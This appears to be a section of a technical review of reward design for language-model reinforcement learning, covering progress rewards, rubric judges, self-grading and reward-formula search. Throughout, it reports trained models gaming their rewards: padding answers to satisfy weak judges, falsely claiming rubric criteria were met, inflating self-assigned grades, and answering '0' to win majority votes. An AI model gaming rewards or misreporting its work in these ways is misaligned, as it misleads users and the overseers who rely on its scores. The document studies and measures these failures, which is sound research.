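A process reward scores each step of an answer, while an outcome reward scores only the result. People can label steps as right or wrong, but this is slow and expensive. Software can instead cut an answer off after a step, have a model finish it many times and count how often the result is correct. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, noted that such automatic scores had improved results by only 1–2% over outcome rewards. They proposed to reward the change in the chance of success, measured with a second policy $\mu$ called the prover. If $V^\mu(s)$ is the prover's chance of completing text $s$ correctly, and $s'$ is the text after step $a$, the reward is

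$$A^\mu(s,a) = V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s).$$

A very strong prover can succeed from almost any text and a very weak one from almost none, so both give nearly every step a reward of 0. The model itself is a useful prover when given several attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. The table compares a step that leaves the model with a 5% chance of success and one that leaves it with a 20% chance.

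| Prover's attempts | 1 | 4 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance after the worse step | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Chance after the better step | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

When Setlur and colleagues used step scores to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

### When a step reward preserves the task

With a discount factor of 1, the progress reward is a potential difference with $\Phi = V^\mu$. Over a whole answer to question $x$ with outcome $r$, the step rewards add up to $r - V^\mu(x)$, because a finished answer's chance of success is its outcome. The 1999 theorem requires a final potential of zero, and here it is $r$. This does not change the best policy, because $r$ is the original reward and is only being counted twice.

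This argument assumes that the learner credits each step with the sum of all the step rewards that follow. But the sum from any state equals the outcome minus a number that depends only on that state. Subtracting such a number doesn't change the average update in a policy-gradient method, so the prover's estimates have no effect on it.

Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own progress reward, in addition to the model's own chance of success:

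$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a).$$

Now the prover can influence what the model learns, but the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the prover has a 50% chance of success before a step. Step A lowers it to 20% and step B raises it to 60%. But the model in training succeeds 50% of the time after A and 40% after B, perhaps because A starts a method that the prover cannot finish. With $\alpha = 5$, the value chosen for the smaller model in the experiments, A receives $0.5 - 1.5 = -1$ and B receives $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$. The model learns to prefer B, although A is better under the original reward. If all later step rewards were included, A would score 0.5 and B −0.1.

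This risk appears in Setlur and colleagues' theorem, where the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the model's possible steps, and smaller when the prover and the model rank those steps very differently.

They trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. The progress reward raised test accuracy by more than 7% compared with the outcome reward alone, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth as many training iterations. The test checks only final answers, so it does not depend on the step scores. The iteration count leaves out the compute used for the step scorer, which learned from over 300,000 partial solutions with 20 completions each, or roughly six million completions.

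Rewarding the prover's chance of success after each step, rather than the change in that chance, failed because the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". This empty step earned a high reward because a capable prover can succeed after it, even though the prover was just as likely to succeed before it. Such a reward is like a bonus for entering a promising state with no penalty for leaving it.

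Rewards based on potential differences can also fail at the end of the answer. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses ratings of the reasoning as potentials, so the step rewards add up to the rating of the finished answer. Because that rating is neither zero nor the original reward, a wrong answer with impressive reasoning could outscore a right one unless the designer combines the rating with correctness in a way that prevents it. *Length Value Model* (2026), which derives potentials from a model of answer length, recommends keeping that model fixed while the policy trains.

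Another approach learns step rewards from outcome labels alone. It trains a reward model whose score for a whole answer is a log-ratio of probabilities, and the score for one step is then

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the reward model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference model. *AgentRM* (2025) writes this as the difference between successive action values. With a related method, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, improved a 7-billion-parameter maths model by 15.1% on average. That figure compares it with the model before reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much the step rewards added to the outcome reward.

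Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) included the missing comparison in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, which first appeared as *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text-based household, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, and a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved. "New" means types of task that the model did not train on.

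| Training reward | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 | 59.1 |
| Plain average of four measurements | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 | 54.9 |
| RLVMR, a hand-designed step reward | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 | – |
| Found by search, then fixed | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 | 60.5 |
| Found by search, changed in rounds | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 | 60.9 |

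Hand-designed rewards helped a great deal in the two simulated worlds, but the plain average lowered the MATH score by more than four points. The average gave equal weight to a correct answer, an answer in the required box, labels such as "Step 1", and the right number appearing anywhere in the text. A wrong answer in a box with step labels therefore earned half the maximum reward. The RLVMR results come from the paper that introduced it, which makes that row a less direct comparison than the others.

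### How models exploit a rubric

For questions without an answer key, many developers use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Criteria are easier to inspect than a single overall score, but the model can learn to satisfy the judge instead of the reader.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often reward hacking occurs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from different developers graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 training iterations, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly accepted criteria that all three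 outside judges rejected.

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for something the answer never stated. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

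A better judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same kind of judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't use the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

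About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. During training, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This fits the idea that the model learned to add material, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test that explanation by changing the rubric weights. They also trained each configuration only once, and the outside judges are language models that may share blind spots.

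Models can also claim success without achieving it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric even when the requested derivation was missing, and the judge could still give it a high score. To correct its measurements, the paper regraded 3,082 suspect answers with instructions to require quoted evidence for each criterion.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family every 20 steps. If the gap between the two score curves grows during training, a constant bias cannot be the reason, because it would shift a judge's whole curve by the same amount. This comparison is similar to reporting the original return separately, except that the stronger judge only estimates the original reward.

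### Revising the rubric as the model improves

A fixed rubric can also stop providing a training signal. If every answer in a group meets a criterion, their rewards all rise equally, and GRPO cancels the increase when it subtracts the group's mean reward. In *OPD Before RL*, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups after 600 training steps, so the rubric could not rank the answers in those groups.

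*RARE* (2026) replaces such exhausted criteria with new ones that address the remaining differences between the model's current answers, then regrades those answers before the next update. The number of criteria and the maximum score for each are fixed, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, also creates new criteria by comparing current answers. When the model began to include irrelevant code, new negative criteria penalised the code and it became less common.

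Like ExpAdaRD, these methods direct the reward towards what the learner has not yet mastered, but they have no equivalent of its invariance constraints. Replacing a criterion that every answer meets removes the penalty for failing it later, so the model could lose the behaviour. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of feedback loops and drifting criteria when the rubric and the model change together. Training scores also stop being comparable over time, because a harder rubric can lower a model's score even as the model improves.

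*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) used eight benchmarks of maths, coding, knowledge and reasoning, all scored without the rubric, to test a model trained with a revised rubric. The model averaged 73.0, compared with 63.5 for training on a reward model's single score for the whole answer and 71.0 for training with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote on request. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a good rubric, and at most two points came from developing it together with the model.

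Revision can be costly. *EvoRubrics* (2026) needs about 80 calls to the judge per training step, compared with 32 for a fixed rubric.

Cheng and colleagues revised the reward's formula instead of a rubric, and their results include the comparison that ExpAdaRD lacked. The last two rows of the table compare policies trained for the same length of time, one with a single reward found by search and one with a sequence of such rewards. The sequence raised the success rate on familiar ScienceWorld tasks from 47.7% to 98.2% and helped on new ALFWorld tasks, but made almost no difference on new ScienceWorld tasks or MATH. The two searches also differed in length and procedure, so revision may not explain the whole gap.

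### Models that grade themselves

A model can also supply its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE on sentiment classification, simple arithmetic and summarisation. One group of models received an external score as its reward. A second group also graded its own answers, but the grades did not affect its reward. A third group received its own grades as the reward.

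When Llama was trained on its own grades for summarisation, those grades rose to about 0.95, while its external score, based on overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. The model trained on the external score instead reached about 0.20 on that score. Self-assigned grades exceeded the external score by 0.92 when they determined the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so much of the overrating was ordinary overconfidence, which the reward made worse. In sentiment classification, where the right answer is clearer, the excess was only about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but kept an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can learn a task and exploit its own grading at the same time.

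Majority voting is a common, less extreme alternative to giving a model direct control of its reward. The model answers a question several times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), this should help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single answer. With two possible answers and three attempts, the majority is right 65% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 35% of the time if that chance is 40%. In the second case, training pushes the model further towards the wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that voting drives a model towards its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

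The model can also learn to agree with itself without solving the problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science problems with rewards based on majority voting. By step 846, it reasoned towards the correct result but then gave "0" as its final answer to unrelated problems. All its attempts agreed, so each received the full reward. *SeRL* (2025) reports the same behaviour in maths and prevents it by filtering the training questions by difficulty.

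When a model grades its own answers by reading them, its grades can also become less accurate during training. In *RLSR* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B graded its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to reach a target number. The grades eventually diverged from the results of an exact check under all three grading prompts, including one written to prevent cheating.

Unlike LIRPG's agents, these models have no outside signal to correct such errors. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers still disagree about when training without correct answers works.

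### Searching for a reward formula

Cheng and colleagues' search brings the outside signal back. A small language model, the proposer, writes a formula that combines simple measurements. In ALFWorld these are success ($g_1$) and the average quality of the steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt ($g_2$, $g_3$ and $g_4$). One formula was

$$R = g_1 + \frac{g_2\,g_3}{2} - \frac{g_4}{3}.$$

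A successful attempt with step scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 earns 1.25. Each formula trains a separate policy, and that policy's success rate on held-out tasks is the reward used to update the proposer's parameters by policy gradient. Unlike LIRPG, this search evaluates each formula over a whole stretch of training and does not have to differentiate through that training.

Eureka shows its language model earlier results but does not train it. Cheng and colleagues tested whether training the model that proposes reward formulas helps, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The policy reached 75.8% accuracy when trained on the outcome alone. With equal search budgets, it reached 76.5% with random formulas, 77.2% with formulas from an unchanged GPT-4o, and 79.2% with formulas from the trained model.

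The search takes far more computation than ordinary training. For the fixed ALFWorld reward, it trained eight policies for 40 epochs in each of 16 rounds, a total of 5,120 epochs on four-fifths of the data, while the final policy needed only 100 epochs. Changing the reward in rounds takes less computation, about as much as eight ordinary training runs. The formulas are short enough for a person to read, but nothing guarantees that they preserve the task. As in Eureka, the only protection is to select formulas by the held-out success of the policies trained on them.

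### What carries over from small control tasks

A language model that earns credit for each item it mentions writes longer answers, much as the bicycle agent rode in circles to collect reward. The results on MATH also show that a denser reward can be worse than a sparse one, as it was in the gridworlds.

The effect of capability is less clear. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more than less capable ones did. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical test with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Exploitation of the weak judge started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at every size. All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, which might find subtler faults.

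ExpRD and ExpAdaRD have not been tested directly in this setting. Both need the values of a good policy in every state, and nobody can list those for every possible text. The prover's success rate is a rough substitute, but Setlur and colleagues used it without constraints to protect the original task. None of these studies compared a language model trained on a score as a plain bonus with one trained on the same score as a proper potential. That comparison would show how much the invariance theorem matters in practice. The studies also did not test whether a reward found with one learning algorithm works with another, although Booth and colleagues found that such rewards often fail to transfer even in a small grid.
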